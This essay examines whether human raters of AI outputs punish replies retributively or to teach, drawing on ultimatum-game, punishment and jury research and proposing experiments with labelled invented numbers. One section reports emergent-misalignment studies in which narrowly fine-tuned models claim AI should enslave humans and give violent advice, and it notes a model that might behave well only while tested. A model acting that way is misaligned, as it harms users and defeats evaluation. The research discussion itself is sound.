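In Experiment 1, 213 people played 24 rounds as the responder, half with an AI proposer and half with a human one. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a later session with more money at stake. The other 103 heard nothing about training. The group told about training rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) but no more of the fair ones. The reported statistics imply a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations for unfair offers.

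These participants may have wanted a generous AI for their own later benefit, so Experiment 2, with about 335 people, added a group whose AI would only ever face other people. This group rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by about 0.7 standard deviations. People who expected to meet their own AI also rejected more than the control group, by about 0.6. The two training groups didn't differ significantly, so self-interest is a poor explanation. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might have trained a fair AI for others in the hope that others would do the same for them, and suggest testing this by removing the later session.

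Participants lost very little money by rejecting unfair offers. Their bonus was 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. These low stakes make the game more like rating, where giving a low score usually costs nothing, but less informative about what people would do with large sums at stake.

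The control group is a bigger problem for studying how people choose when they know their choices won't affect an AI. The researchers didn't mention training to this group, so its members were never told that their choices would have no effect. The training groups also saw a webcam icon in every round as a reminder that an AI was learning from them. People who feel watched may try harder to look principled, so some of the difference between the groups could come from the icon. A better control group would have seen the same icon and been told that the AI had finished learning.

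Treiman and colleagues also didn't tell participants how the AI would learn. If it learned to maximise its own earnings, rejecting low offers would teach it to offer more. If it learned to minimise the participant's earnings, a rejection would count as a success, because the participant got nothing. Treiman and colleagues expect people to be more punitive toward an AI that they know is trying to maximise its own rewards. This uncertainty is easier to remove in a rating experiment, because the experimenter can tell raters how training will use their scores.

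### Is it habit, intuition or a lesson?

People may keep punishing when they no longer have a reason to teach. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people again changed their behaviour when training an AI, whether or not they could benefit from the training. The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still behaved differently, and the researchers conclude that the new behaviour had become habitual.

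An observer who saw only the second session might mistake this persistence for retribution, since participants were still punishing unfair offers even though this could no longer train an AI. But they might instead have acted out of habit, doubted that the training was over, wanted to be consistent, or come to find low offers less acceptable than before.

A rater who keeps taking points off a model that can't change may be doing it out of habit, or may never have believed that the points would have no effect. Research on habits has a similar problem. One common test makes a reward less valuable and measures whether people keep responding for it. *The evaluation of devaluation* argues that the apparent habits in one version of this test came from shortcomings in how experimenters devalued the reward.

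Two years of follow-up work have made the motives somewhat clearer. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) had participants train an AI to respond to proposals that they or other people would make later. Participants rejected unfair offers even though accepting them would have earned them more, both immediately and in future. From three experiments, Treiman and colleagues infer that people rely more on intuition than deliberation when they train AI. The rejections are good evidence that participants weren't trying to maximise their earnings, but weaker evidence that they relied on intuition, because someone could decide after careful thought that an AI should refuse unfair offers.

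*Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, WashU's account of the 2024 experiments, notes that the researchers didn't ask participants about their motives. Kool cautions there that people may not have been thinking about future consequences at all. The extra rejections could therefore partly reflect anger that talk of training made stronger, rather than attempts to teach the AI.

*Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), a follow-up study, is the closest recent work on telling people how their data will be used. Some participants could choose whether to contribute to AI training and whether to read about how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most opted in, but most didn't read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment,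 participants spent about as long reading a detailed explanation as a brief one, and the two explanations changed their behaviour similarly.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that information about training changes behaviour only when people engage with it. But participants chose whether to read the information, and people who care more about fairness may also be more curious about what an AI will learn from them. Either way, a single line in a rater's instructions could easily have no effect. If raters who were told their ratings would change the model behaved no differently from raters who were told the opposite, the experimenter would need to know whether they had read the line.

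### Scores as messages

Raters who expect a model to learn may still misunderstand how it learns, because training will treat their ratings as rewards when they meant them as messages. Ho and colleagues studied this mismatch with the virtual dog. Participants had to teach it to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden, using feedback that ranged from -1 (an electric shock) to 1 (a few treats).

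A dog that only wants rewards picks the actions that maximise

$$f_t + \gamma f_{t+1} + \gamma^2 f_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $f_t$ is the feedback at step $t$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is how much the dog values each later step. Suppose it gets 1 for every step toward the house and -0.5 for every step back. If it cares about the future almost as much as the present, it can gain about 0.5 every time it steps back and forward again, so it may never go inside. A dog that treats feedback as a message instead works out which lesson the teacher probably has in mind:

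$$P(\text{lesson} \mid \text{feedback}) \propto P(\text{lesson}) \prod_i P(f_i \mid \text{action}_i, \text{lesson})$$

It would conclude that stepping forward is right and stepping back is wrong, and then go home.

In the first experiment, 36 of 39 participants gave feedback that would have rewarded the dog for walking in at least one loop. A six-step loop through the garden earned it 1.20 on average. The pattern was nearly as common when the feedback was purely physical, from shocks to biscuits (36 of 40), or purely verbal, from harsh scolding to strong praise (35 of 40). Participants adjusted a little. After a dog had performed perfectly for seven days, the six-step loop earned only 0.19, which wasn't significantly different from zero. But they still rewarded the individual steps along the path, even though a teacher worried about loops could have stopped rewarding them.

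Participants also differed in what they gave feedback on. Fifteen of the 39 marked each action as right or wrong, while 16 mostly rewarded the dog for being on the path, even if it was walking away from the house. An algorithm can allow for this if it has information about how a trainer teaches. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed two algorithms that treat feedback as discrete communication, whose meaning depends on the trainer's strategy as well as the behaviour being taught. A reward model that ignores how raters use the scale can't distinguish a one-star score that means "wrong" from one that means "extremely harmful".

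If a model can't learn, raters who take points off only to tell it something should stop. They may still want to tell the developer, or the researcher who reads the scores. An experimenter can promise that the developer won't see the scores, but somebody has to analyse the data, so raters will always have some audience.

### An experiment with three copies of a model

An experimenter could run the futility manipulation without lying to anyone by using a small open-weight model, which researchers can download and retrain. The experimenter would first collect the model's replies to questions about children's painkillers. Some would be harmful, recommending ten times the correct dose, and others harmless, with the correct dose. All would be polite. The experimenter would then make three copies of the model and randomly assign each rater to one of them:

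- The updated copy will train on the raters' scores, so that replies like the ones they mark down become rarer.
- The frozen copy will stay in use in the laboratory, but nobody will train it, or any other model, on these scores.
- The retired copy has gone out of use to save money. Nobody will run it again or train another model on these scores.

The raters would see the same replies, with the correct dose printed beside each one, and take between 0 and 10 points off. They should judge every reply as if a parent had just received it. Otherwise, a rater could sensibly decide that a retired model's advice no longer endangers anyone. The experimenters should also tell raters that the model was retired to save money, because raters might otherwise think that retirement was its punishment and that a low score would be excessive.

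Before scoring, raters would answer questions about whether anyone will train the model on their scores and whether anyone will use the model again. Those who answer incorrectly would reread the instructions and retry. The analysis should keep everyone in their original group, because excluding people who fail could leave more diligent raters in one group than in another. Each rater should score only one copy, since the 2024 experiments suggest that people carry their behaviour over from training to a situation without it.

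Suppose the average penalties are as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| Reply | Updated copy | Frozen copy | Retired copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Harmless | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Harm effect (harmful minus harmless) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The harm effect is the extra penalty for the overdose. Subtracting the penalty for harmless replies removes any general tendency to be harsher or more lenient with one copy. The part that depends on efficacy is then

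$$(5.0 - 1.0) - (4.2 - 1.2) = 4.0 - 3.0 = 1.0$$

Comparing only the harmful replies would give 0.8, because raters in this example are slightly harsher on the frozen copy's harmless replies.

If the harm effect were 3.0 for the frozen copy and 2.0 for the retired one, part of the effect would depend on whether the model was still in use. Some raters might give low scores to warn its users or get it withdrawn, which are forward-looking aims unrelated to training.

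If the harm effect has a standard deviation of 2.5 points across raters, about 100 raters per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.0 point (0.4 standard deviations). Ruling out a small difference between the frozen and retired copies would take many more raters.

### Why the remaining 3.0 points are not all retribution

Even if 1.0 point of the harm effect is consequence-tracking, the other 3.0 need not be retributive, because honest reporters also ignore whether their rating will change the model. If they think the overdose deserves a score 3 points lower, they will take off those points for all three copies, so a group with no retributive raters could produce the same numbers.

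Retribution could therefore contribute anywhere from zero to 3.0 points to the harm effect for the frozen copy.

Even this bound may not apply to the updated copy. A secret fine still costs the wrongdoer money, but some retributive raters may not bother to punish a model that their score can't affect. The 1.0 point that disappears would then include their retribution as well as the punishment meant to teach the model, so it is an uncertain measure of consequence-tracking.

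### Collecting a harm estimate and a paid penalty

The experimenter can narrow the range by measuring reported harm separately. Each rater would estimate how many parents in 100 would follow the advice and how badly it would hurt a child. Another group would use the same 10-point scale only to report harm. If their scores for the overdose and the correct dose differed by 2.6 points, honest reporting could account for 2.6 of the 3.0 points, leaving 0.4 to explain. This comparison makes sense only if the two groups give similar harm estimates. Half the raters should give their estimates before scoring and half afterwards, in case thinking about harm changes the scores.

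Raters could then pay for an extra penalty. They might start with a 50-cent bonus and spend any of it on penalty points. For the updated copy, each point would make training push harder against the reply. For the other two copies, a computer would record the points and then delete them. Raters who only want to report honestly have already done so and have no reason to pay, while those who want to teach the model have a reason only when it can learn.

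Suppose, again with invented numbers, that raters spend 18 cents on harmful replies and 4 on harmless ones for the updated copy, but 6 and 3 for the frozen copy. The extra spending on harmful replies falls from 14 cents to 3 when the penalty is futile. Only about a fifth of it remains, compared with three-quarters of the harm effect in the free scores. That would suggest that most of the remaining 3.0 points were honest reports. However, the experimenter can't subtract cents from points, and charging for any penalty will discourage some people who would have imposed it for free.

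The last 3 cents could still come from a wish to express disapproval. *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?* found that people sometimes prefer a punishment that only communicates to one that imposes a cost. Raters should therefore have a free comment box to say what is wrong with the reply before they decide whether to pay. If they still pay to penalise a frozen model, retribution becomes a more plausible explanation. If nobody pays, a point that a computer deletes may be too weak a punishment to satisfy anyone.

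Stakes of 50 cents may also be too small to make people think. A lottery could raise the stakes cheaply, because the experimenter would pay only the winner. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much they would give to charity if they won. Raters could similarly decide how much of a lottery prize they would give up to penalise a reply.

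### Lost effort, disbelief, habit and guidelines

Raters who learn that nobody will use their scores may stop paying attention. If a quarter of those scoring the frozen copy stopped reading and gave everything the same score, the harm effect would fall from 4.0 to 3.0 even if the others scored as before. That drop would be indistinguishable from the whole effect of efficacy in the example. The 3.0 would also be too low to serve as an upper bound for attentive raters, whose harm effect would still be 4.0.

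The experimenter should therefore pay all groups equally for careful work. A bonus for correctly reporting the dose in each reply would reward attention without rewarding any particular score. Reading times and answers about the dose would show whether one group was less careful. Paying raters for agreeing with each other would be a bad substitute, because it would give them a reason to guess how others usually score an overdose.

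Disbelief has the opposite effect on the bound. Raters know that companies train models on people's feedback, so some will suspect that the frozen copy can still learn. If they keep trying to teach it, the remaining harm effect will look more retributive than it is. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* sets a useful precedent, since all participants were told that the study involved no deception. With the three copies, an experimenter could truthfully make the same promise.

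Raters should also state, after scoring, how likely they think it is that their scores will change the model. Suppose the average answer is 80% for the updated copy and 30% for the frozen one. A difference of 50 percentage points in belief then goes with a difference of 1.0 in the harm effect. If the harm effect rises in a straight line with belief, and the instructions affect scores only by changing that belief, the harm effect among raters who were certain that their scores were futile would be

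$$3.0 - 0.3 \times \frac{1.0}{0.8 - 0.3} = 2.4$$

The upper bound falls from 3.0 to 2.4. The second assumption fails if raters of the frozen copy also put in less effort, which is another reason to measure attention.

People can believe in their own influence without good evidence. In one of Ho and colleagues' experiments, the dog's improvement was programmed in advance and participants could not affect it, but all 37 rated themselves above the midpoint of the scale as trainers. If the frozen copy's replies happened to get better during the session, raters might conclude that their scores had caused the improvement, so the replies should appear in a random order for each rater.

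Habit is harder to remove, because professional raters may have scored thousands of replies for models that did change. They may take points off a frozen model's replies without thinking about why. The experimenter could recruit both professionals and people who have never rated AI outputs. If only the professionals still took points off after being told the model wouldn't change, habit or training would be a better explanation than retribution. An unfamiliar scale would also help, because people who normally click one star for a dangerous reply would have to think about what number to give.

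Written guidelines can lead raters on their first day to give the same scores that experienced raters give out of habit. If the guidelines require the lowest score for dangerous medical advice, a conscientious rater will give that score to all three copies. The harm effect might then be 4.0 for every copy, which would show only that raters follow instructions. Giving the guidelines to a random half of each group would show how much they affect scores. If new raters' harm effect for the frozen copy was 3.0 with the guidelines and 2.0 without them, a third of the apparent upper bound on retribution would come from following the guidelines.

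## Do raters penalise bad intent and bad character when the harm stays the same?

Changing the model's apparent intent might separate retribution from honest reporting, because it leaves the harm unchanged. Telling raters that their scores will have no effect can't separate the two. Psychologists have found that intent and character strongly affect how people judge each other.

### Belief, desire and result

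*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) separated what someone thinks and wants from what they cause. In one scenario, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or doesn't, and either thinks the heat will burn it or doesn't. The partner either gets burned or lets go in time.

These facts combine in eight ways, and Cushman wrote all eight versions of each of eight scenarios. Participants read one version of each scenario. Different groups of 160 people rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the behaviour was, how forbidden it was, how much blame the person deserved and how much punishment. The table shows how much of the variation in average ratings each fact explained.

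| Question | Belief | Desire | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The result mattered much more for punishment than for wrongness, but belief and desire together still explained 68% of the variation in punishment. These percentages don't describe individuals, because Cushman averaged at least ten people's answers to each version before calculating them. They also depend on the scenarios, so the result might have explained more if the partner had died.

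The wording of the question matters too. A rater who answers "how bad was this?" may respond to intent more than a rater who decides how many points a reply should lose, so an experiment should use the question that working raters answer. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, add that people sometimes infer what someone was thinking from the outcome. A rater who sees a tenfold overdose might conclude that the model intended it. An experimenter who wants to vary intent should state it explicitly and keep the outcome the same.

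In a later experiment, Cushman described a runner, Brown, who sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad in the false belief that they will kill him. In one version the rival is unharmed, and in the other he dies from hazelnuts that were already in the salad. Brown does the same thing in both, but 34.5% of participants gave him no prison time when the hazelnuts killed his rival, compared with 19.5% when the rival was unharmed. In a second sample the figures were 45% and 16%. Cushman proposes that finding another cause for the death stops some people from considering Brown's intent at all. He tested only one pair of stories, but the result suggests that if a model tries to poison a child and fails, the child should stay well in every version, because an unrelated illness could make raters more lenient.

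Cushman's results don't establish that people punish bad intent for retributive reasons. Someone who wants to burn her partner's hand may well try again, and the scenarios didn't rule this out.

### Outrage at nearly harmless acts

Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2015) argue in *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment* that people often care less about whether an act is wrong than about whether the person who did it is bad, so acts that do little harm can provoke outrage because they reveal a lot about character. In one study they describe, a man mutters a racial slur about a coworker and nobody hears it. Participants thought this was less immoral than physically assaulting the coworker, but a clearer sign of bad character.

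Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011), in *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms*, found the same split among 273 adults. Each read about a man who learned that his girlfriend had cheated on him and beat up either her or her cat. Some participants rated the act and others rated the man, on scales from 0 to 100 where higher was worse. They rated beating the girlfriend as the worse act (80 against 73), but gave the man who beat the cat the worse character rating (61 against 51).

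This is weaker evidence for retribution than it may seem, because the rating of the act included how much punishment it deserved, and the man with the worse character did not get the harsher rating. Raters might similarly think a contemptuous model has a nasty character without taking more points off its reply, so experimenters should measure the points deducted as well as impressions of character.

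In another study, Tannenbaum and colleagues asked 81 adults to choose between two candidates for chief executive. One wanted a salary of $2 million. The other wanted $1 million and a signing bonus worth $40,000, in the form of cash, a marble table or a marble table engraved with his portrait. On a scale from -3 to 3, where positive numbers favoured the cheaper candidate, the average preference was 0.83 with the cash, -0.54 with the plain table and -1.04 with the engraved one. The reported averages and standard deviations imply that only the engraved table clearly made people prefer the more expensive candidate, although the cheaper candidate was less popular with either table than with cash.

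Hiring is a decision about the future, so it makes sense to care about character. Participants expected the candidate with the engraved table to make worse business decisions, and if they were right, avoiding him could have been worth the money. Uhlmann and colleagues describe a study that comes closer to punishment for character. Signs that a murderer had enjoyed the killing made people more likely to recommend the death penalty, although they didn't think the killing was any more wrong. But they may have feared that a murderer who enjoys killing would do it again.

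Landy and Uhlmann (2018), in *Morality is Personal*, call the evidence for this person-centred view highly replicable. Uhlmann helped to develop the view, so their assessment isn't independent. Still, the finding that people draw strong conclusions about character from minor acts seems fairly solid. It is less clear whether they punish bad character for its own sake.

### What can stand for intent in an AI output?

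People disagree about whether language models have intentions, but an experiment on raters only needs outputs that appear to show them. A model could state its aim in the reply, for instance by telling a parent that it hopes their child gets worse. But reading this would upset the parent, so the harm would change along with the intent.

A reasoning trace, the text that some models generate while working toward an answer, is more useful. The experimenter can tell raters that the parent never saw it. A trace can show the model's goal and whether its reasoning identifies the dose as wrong, which correspond to Cushman's desire and belief. It can also show that a bad reply was an accident, for example when a model with the goal of helping misreads a child's weight of 10 kg as 100 kg and recommends ten times the correct dose.

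Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a model on six kinds of bad data, including insecure code and bad medical advice. Some of the resulting models described themselves as harmful, but others produced harmful outputs while identifying as well-behaved AI systems. Raters who trust a friendly trace could therefore be wrong about the model's intent. An experiment could still test the raters' motives, because the test depends on what they believe, but the results would apply only to rating tasks in which people see traces.

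### Building pairs with equal harm

A controlled pair for tone could keep the medical advice identical and change only the opening sentence:

> **Neutral.** The label on the bottle lists the dose by weight. For a child of 10 kg, give 5 ml and wait at least six hours before giving more.

> **Contemptuous.** Anyone who can read a label would know this already. For a child of 10 kg, give 5 ml and wait at least six hours before giving more.

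The insult could still hurt the parent or put them off asking again. To rule out these harms, the experimenter could tell raters that a filter deleted the opening sentence of every reply before the parent saw it, which would make the insult like the slur that nobody heard.

A pair for intent could end in the same polite, correct reply and change only the trace. In this example 5 ml is the correct dose, and both traces wrongly assume that it is normally 0.5 ml:

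> **Benign trace.** I want this child to get better. The normal dose is 0.5 ml, but this syrup is ten times weaker than usual, so I'll recommend 5 ml.

> **Malicious trace.** I want this child to get ill. The normal dose is 0.5 ml, and ten times that should be enough, so I'll recommend 5 ml.

Both models reach the correct dose by luck. If only the malicious one had made a mistake, raters might have penalised it for incompetence. Experimenters should tell all raters to score only the reply the parent received.

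The experimenter should then check that people think both versions are equally harmful. Raters who have just given a low score may exaggerate the harm to justify it, so a separate group could read the same materials and estimate how many parents in 100 would follow the reply, how badly a child would be hurt and how upset the parent would be. The estimates for the two versions could still differ, since people sometimes judge intended harms to be larger.

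The experimenter should decide beforehand how large a difference in judged harm between the paired versions is acceptable, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one unit of harm justifies one penalty point and the limit is 0.3 units. If raters judge the malicious version 0.1 units more harmful, with a 90% confidence interval from -0.05 to 0.25, the pair passes because the whole interval is within the limit. A 3-point difference in penalty would then be far too large for judged harm to explain. Experimenters could later run the same pairs through a reward model.

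### Is a sneer a useful warning?

A rater who marks down contempt might reasonably say that a contemptuous model is more likely to do something dangerous later. Uhlmann and colleagues defend character-based judgments of people in much the same way. They argue that letting character influence other judgments is irrational only if the information about character is irrelevant, and they cite evidence that cruelty to animals predicts other antisocial behaviour.

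Research on language models considerably strengthens this objection. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans and by giving violent advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. On selected questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none before the training. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model.

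The same insecure code didn't have a similar effect when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for it, perhaps for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's perceived intent explains the difference. If so, a rater who wants to predict a model's behaviour has a good reason to care why it produced a flawed answer.

Evidence also links sarcasm to worse conduct. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) searched for patterns of activity inside a model that might explain emergent misalignment. It found a "toxic persona" pattern and several related to sarcasm, including one that responds most strongly to long passages of sarcastic bad advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment training strengthened patterns related to sarcasm, deception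 and manipulation across four models. Artificially strengthening single patterns made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

Even silly faults may help predict how a model behaves elsewhere. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, a forum post, reports getting emergent misalignment on the first try with training data that mentioned poo for no reason. But different faults may predict different behaviour. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, another forum post, reports that training on swearing produced a different kind of bad character. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions, so a rater who assumes that any rude model would also poison a child is probably overreacting.

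Bad character may not fully explain nasty replies either. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training can also damage a model's ability to play distinct characters. A nasty reply could then reflect that damage more than bad character, although a damaged model is also likely to make more mistakes.

The experiments mostly start with known bad training and measure what follows. A rater has to reason in the other direction, from one bad reply to the model behind it. Suppose that 1% of models have a broad fault, and that faulty models sneer in 20% of replies while sound ones sneer in 1%. The probability that a model is faulty, given one sneer, is

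$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.20}{0.01 \times 0.20 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 17\%$$

These numbers are invented, but they show how a single sneer could justify real concern. If sound models sneered in 10% of replies, the probability would be only about 2%. So the penalty that contempt deserves on forward-looking grounds depends heavily on how often sound models sneer.

One lenient score for a contemptuous reply is unlikely to make the model worse in general, though a rater might also worry that it will. Betley and colleagues report that, when Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, the code examples caused emergent misalignment only when at least 75% of them were insecure. Rewarding contemptuous replies throughout training would be more worrying. Betley and colleagues also warn that their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

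None of this applies to raters whose instructions are to report only the harm of this reply, however worrying the trace is.

### Fixing what raters expect

The best way to answer the objection is to give raters the same evidence about how each version will behave in future. The experimenter could tell them how many of the model's replies to 10,000 other test questions were harmful in any way, including insults. If raters believe that the benign and malicious models have the same record, the malicious trace no longer gives them a reason to expect worse conduct.

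Some raters should read that 10 replies were harmful, others that 100 were, and others nothing about a test. The average penalties might then look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Test result | Benign trace | Malicious trace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 harmful replies | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 harmful replies | 2.5 | 4.3 | 1.8 |

In this example, raters who see no test result score the malicious model 3.0 points lower. Holding the result fixed reduces that penalty by 1.2 points, which suggests that raters had penalised malice partly because they expected the model to behave worse. The remaining 1.8 points are a better candidate for retribution. Raters also took off 1.5 more points when the test result was worse, so they must have used it. If they had ignored it, the remaining penalty would be very weak evidence of retribution.

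Raters may not fully believe the test. After reading a model's plan to make a child ill, they could suspect that it behaved well only because it knew it was being tested. The experimenter should ask raters, after they score, how many harmful replies they expect in the next 10,000. Suppose the group with the worse test result expects 60 more harmful replies and gives a penalty 1.5 points higher. Each extra expected harmful reply then adds about 0.025 points. If raters with the same test result still expect 8 more harmful replies from the malicious model, those 8 replies account for about 0.2 of the remaining 1.8 points. The calculation assumes that penalties rise linearly with expected harm, and that the test result affects penalties only through those expectations.

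### Why not just adjust for raters' beliefs?

Skipping the test results, asking raters what they expect the model to do and adjusting for their answers statistically would be easier. But it would be much less convincing, mainly because people's answers are a noisy measure of what they believe.

Suppose that no rater is retributive, and that malice raises the penalty by $G$ points only because raters expect worse conduct. Let $\rho$ be the reliability of the question about future conduct, meaning the share of the variation in answers within each group that reflects real differences in belief. If the rest is random error, a regression that adjusts for the answers will still attribute to malice

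$$G(1-\rho)$$

With a gap of 3.0 points and a reliability of 0.6, the adjusted effect is 1.2 points. An experimenter could easily mistake this for retribution, although these raters have no retributive motive. Adding participants would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

Adjusting for raters' predictions can also hide retribution. Anger may lead a rater both to give a lower score and to predict worse behaviour, or the rater may predict worse behaviour to justify the score. The adjustment would then remove some of the anger's effect on the penalty. Test results that the experimenter assigns at random can't depend on how angry a rater already is.

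In their study of executives, Tannenbaum and colleagues asked participants how much each candidate's request revealed about him. The answers accounted for 19.5% of the effect of the bonus on participants' evaluations. But the evaluation combined integrity, expected behaviour and hiring preference, so we can't tell from the analysis whether participants would still have rejected the candidate who requested the marble table if they had expected him to do the job just as well. Giving participants the same performance record for every candidate would have tested this directly.

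## Are penalties more proportionate when outputs are compared side by side?

A rater who scores one reply at a time may take the same number of points off a reply that insults the user and a reply that leads to an overdose, without deciding that they are equally bad. Judging an output alone is called separate evaluation, and judging it beside others is called joint evaluation. In punishment research, people often change their penalties when they switch between the two. A similar change in ratings of AI outputs would be good evidence that separate scores are out of proportion to harm, but poor evidence that raters have retributive motives.

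### Large eagles and small cabins

Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001) argue in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* that when people judge a wrong on its own, they compare it with others of its kind. In their example, most people would call an eagle large and a cabin small, although they know that cabins are bigger, because they think of the eagle among other birds and the cabin among other buildings.

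They suggest, from casual observation, that a dinner guest who pushes his plate away in disgust and mutters something nasty about the hostess can provoke more indignation than an official whose misconduct does far more harm. A rude chatbot is like that guest. A rater who sees only the insulting reply to the parent may compare it with other chatbots' manners, and find it terrible by that standard, while one who sees only the polite reply with the tenfold dose may compare it with other medical errors, some of them much worse.

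If this is right, joint evaluation should make little difference when both faults are of the same kind. A severe burn seems worse than a sprained ankle whether people see the injuries separately or together, because they compare both with other injuries. Likewise, people should rank two dosage errors in the same order either way, but their ranking of an insult and a dosage error might change.

Some features may also be easier to judge in isolation than others, a property called evaluability. Anyone can recognise an insult, but someone without medical training may have no idea whether 50 ml is a lot of painkiller. A rater who doesn't know that a dose is dangerous could therefore give it the same score as a rater who does know but judges it by the standard of medical errors.

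### Shared outrage and erratic awards

People can agree about how bad a wrong is and still choose very different penalties. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) reports this result from an experiment on punitive damages. According to a working paper on the same experiment, *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997), 899 people recruited from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, each judged ten cases in which a product had injured someone. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and another rated how severely to punish it, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group set punitive damages in dollars.

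The researchers then simulated juries by drawing 12 answers at random and taking the median. When they compared two sets of juries on the same 28 versions of the cases, the typical correlation was 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment, but 0.42 for dollars. The juries' ratings on the 0 to 6 punishment scale predicted the whole sample's typical dollar awards better than the juries' own dollar awards did (0.77 against 0.69).

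The explanation is that a dollar scale has no upper limit and nobody had told the participants what any amount stood for. Two people might agree that one wrong is five times as bad as another, yet one might choose penalties of 10 and 2 and the other 40 and 8. Psychologists who study brightness or loudness solve this problem by telling everyone what number, called the modulus, to give a reference light or sound. Setting the penalty for a mildly rude reply at 1 point, as suggested for the dosage vignettes, would give raters of AI outputs a modulus.

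A scale with fixed ends makes raters agree more, but it doesn't make their penalties proportionate. They could all give an insult 5 out of 6 because they compare it with polite conversation.

Discussion is less effective than a reference point at making penalties proportionate. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes a later experiment with about 3,000 people, in which six-person juries discussed a case before reaching a verdict. In 27% of cases, the jury's award was at least as high as the highest amount any member had favoured beforehand. Raters who discuss their disagreements might also reach harsher penalties rather than more proportionate ones.

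### Adding a case of another kind

To test how a comparison changes penalties, Sunstein and colleagues recruited 1,035 people in Travis County who were eligible for jury service. The *Stanford Law Review* published the final version of the study in 2002. Each participant saw one of three pairs of legal cases:

| Pair | Physical injury | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | A childproof cap fails and a child needs hospital treatment | A company sells repainted cars as new |
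| B | A surgeon ignores safety rules and injures a patient | A distributor breaks a contract and damages a supplier's business |
| C | A defective steering system fails and a driver is hurt | A trustee manipulates a trust to enrich a favoured client |

Participants first judged one case from the pair alone. They then read the other case, said whether it deserved more, less or the same punishment, and judged it on the same scale as the first. Some rated the punishment from 0 to 8, and others chose punitive damages in dollars. In every case the defendant was a large company that already had to pay $500,000 in compensation.

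The median award for a physical injury, averaged over the three cases, was $1 million when people judged the injury alone and $2.25 million when they compared it with a financial harm. The injury award rose in all three cases, while awards for financial harm didn't change significantly. Ratings from 0 to 8 followed the same pattern. So did donations to good causes, with people offering more for a health programme, such as skin cancer checks for farm workers, after considering an environmental one, such as protecting dolphins.

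Sunstein and colleagues call these shifts "judgment reversals", but they use the term for any large shift, even one that leaves the order of the two cases unchanged. The higher award for injuries therefore doesn't mean that people originally thought the repainted cars were worse than the injured child.

They infer from the dollar awards that outrage itself depends on what people compare a case with, since a dollar is supposed to mean the same thing in every case. Their own earlier work weakens this inference. It found that people have little idea how to turn outrage into dollars, so participants could have felt just as outraged as before and translated it into dollars differently.

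People also always made the comparison second, after practising on another case. Practice alone can't easily explain why injury awards more than doubled while financial awards barely moved. But asking which case deserved more punishment may have encouraged people to give the two cases different penalties. An experiment on AI outputs could avoid both problems by showing the two replies at once and asking only for scores.

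There is also some evidence from real courts, in an analysis by Eisenberg, Rachlinski and Wells that Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues discuss in *Is Incoherence Outrageous?* (2002). Juries, which hear one case, set punitive damages at about the same multiple of compensation whether or not anyone had been physically hurt. Judges, who hear many kinds of case, set a much higher multiple when someone had been hurt. We would expect this difference if experience leads judges to compare each case with other kinds. However, judges and juries may hear different sorts of cases, and Sunstein and colleagues know of no direct evidence that judges think about other kinds of case when making a decision.

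A professional rater who has scored thousands of replies is more like a judge than a juror, and may already give fairly proportionate scores to single replies. This is another reason to recruit newcomers as well.

### Scores and choices in AI feedback

Developers can collect feedback pointwise, by asking people to score each reply, or pairwise, by asking which of two replies is better. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds for replies from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. People scored single replies from 1 to 7. Separately, people chose the better of two replies or called them equal. The researchers then turned the scores into choices by treating the higher-scoring reply as the winner.

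The two methods gave the same verdict in only 40.6% of 500 comparisons, but in most of the disagreements (45% of all comparisons) one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods picked opposite winners in 14.2%.

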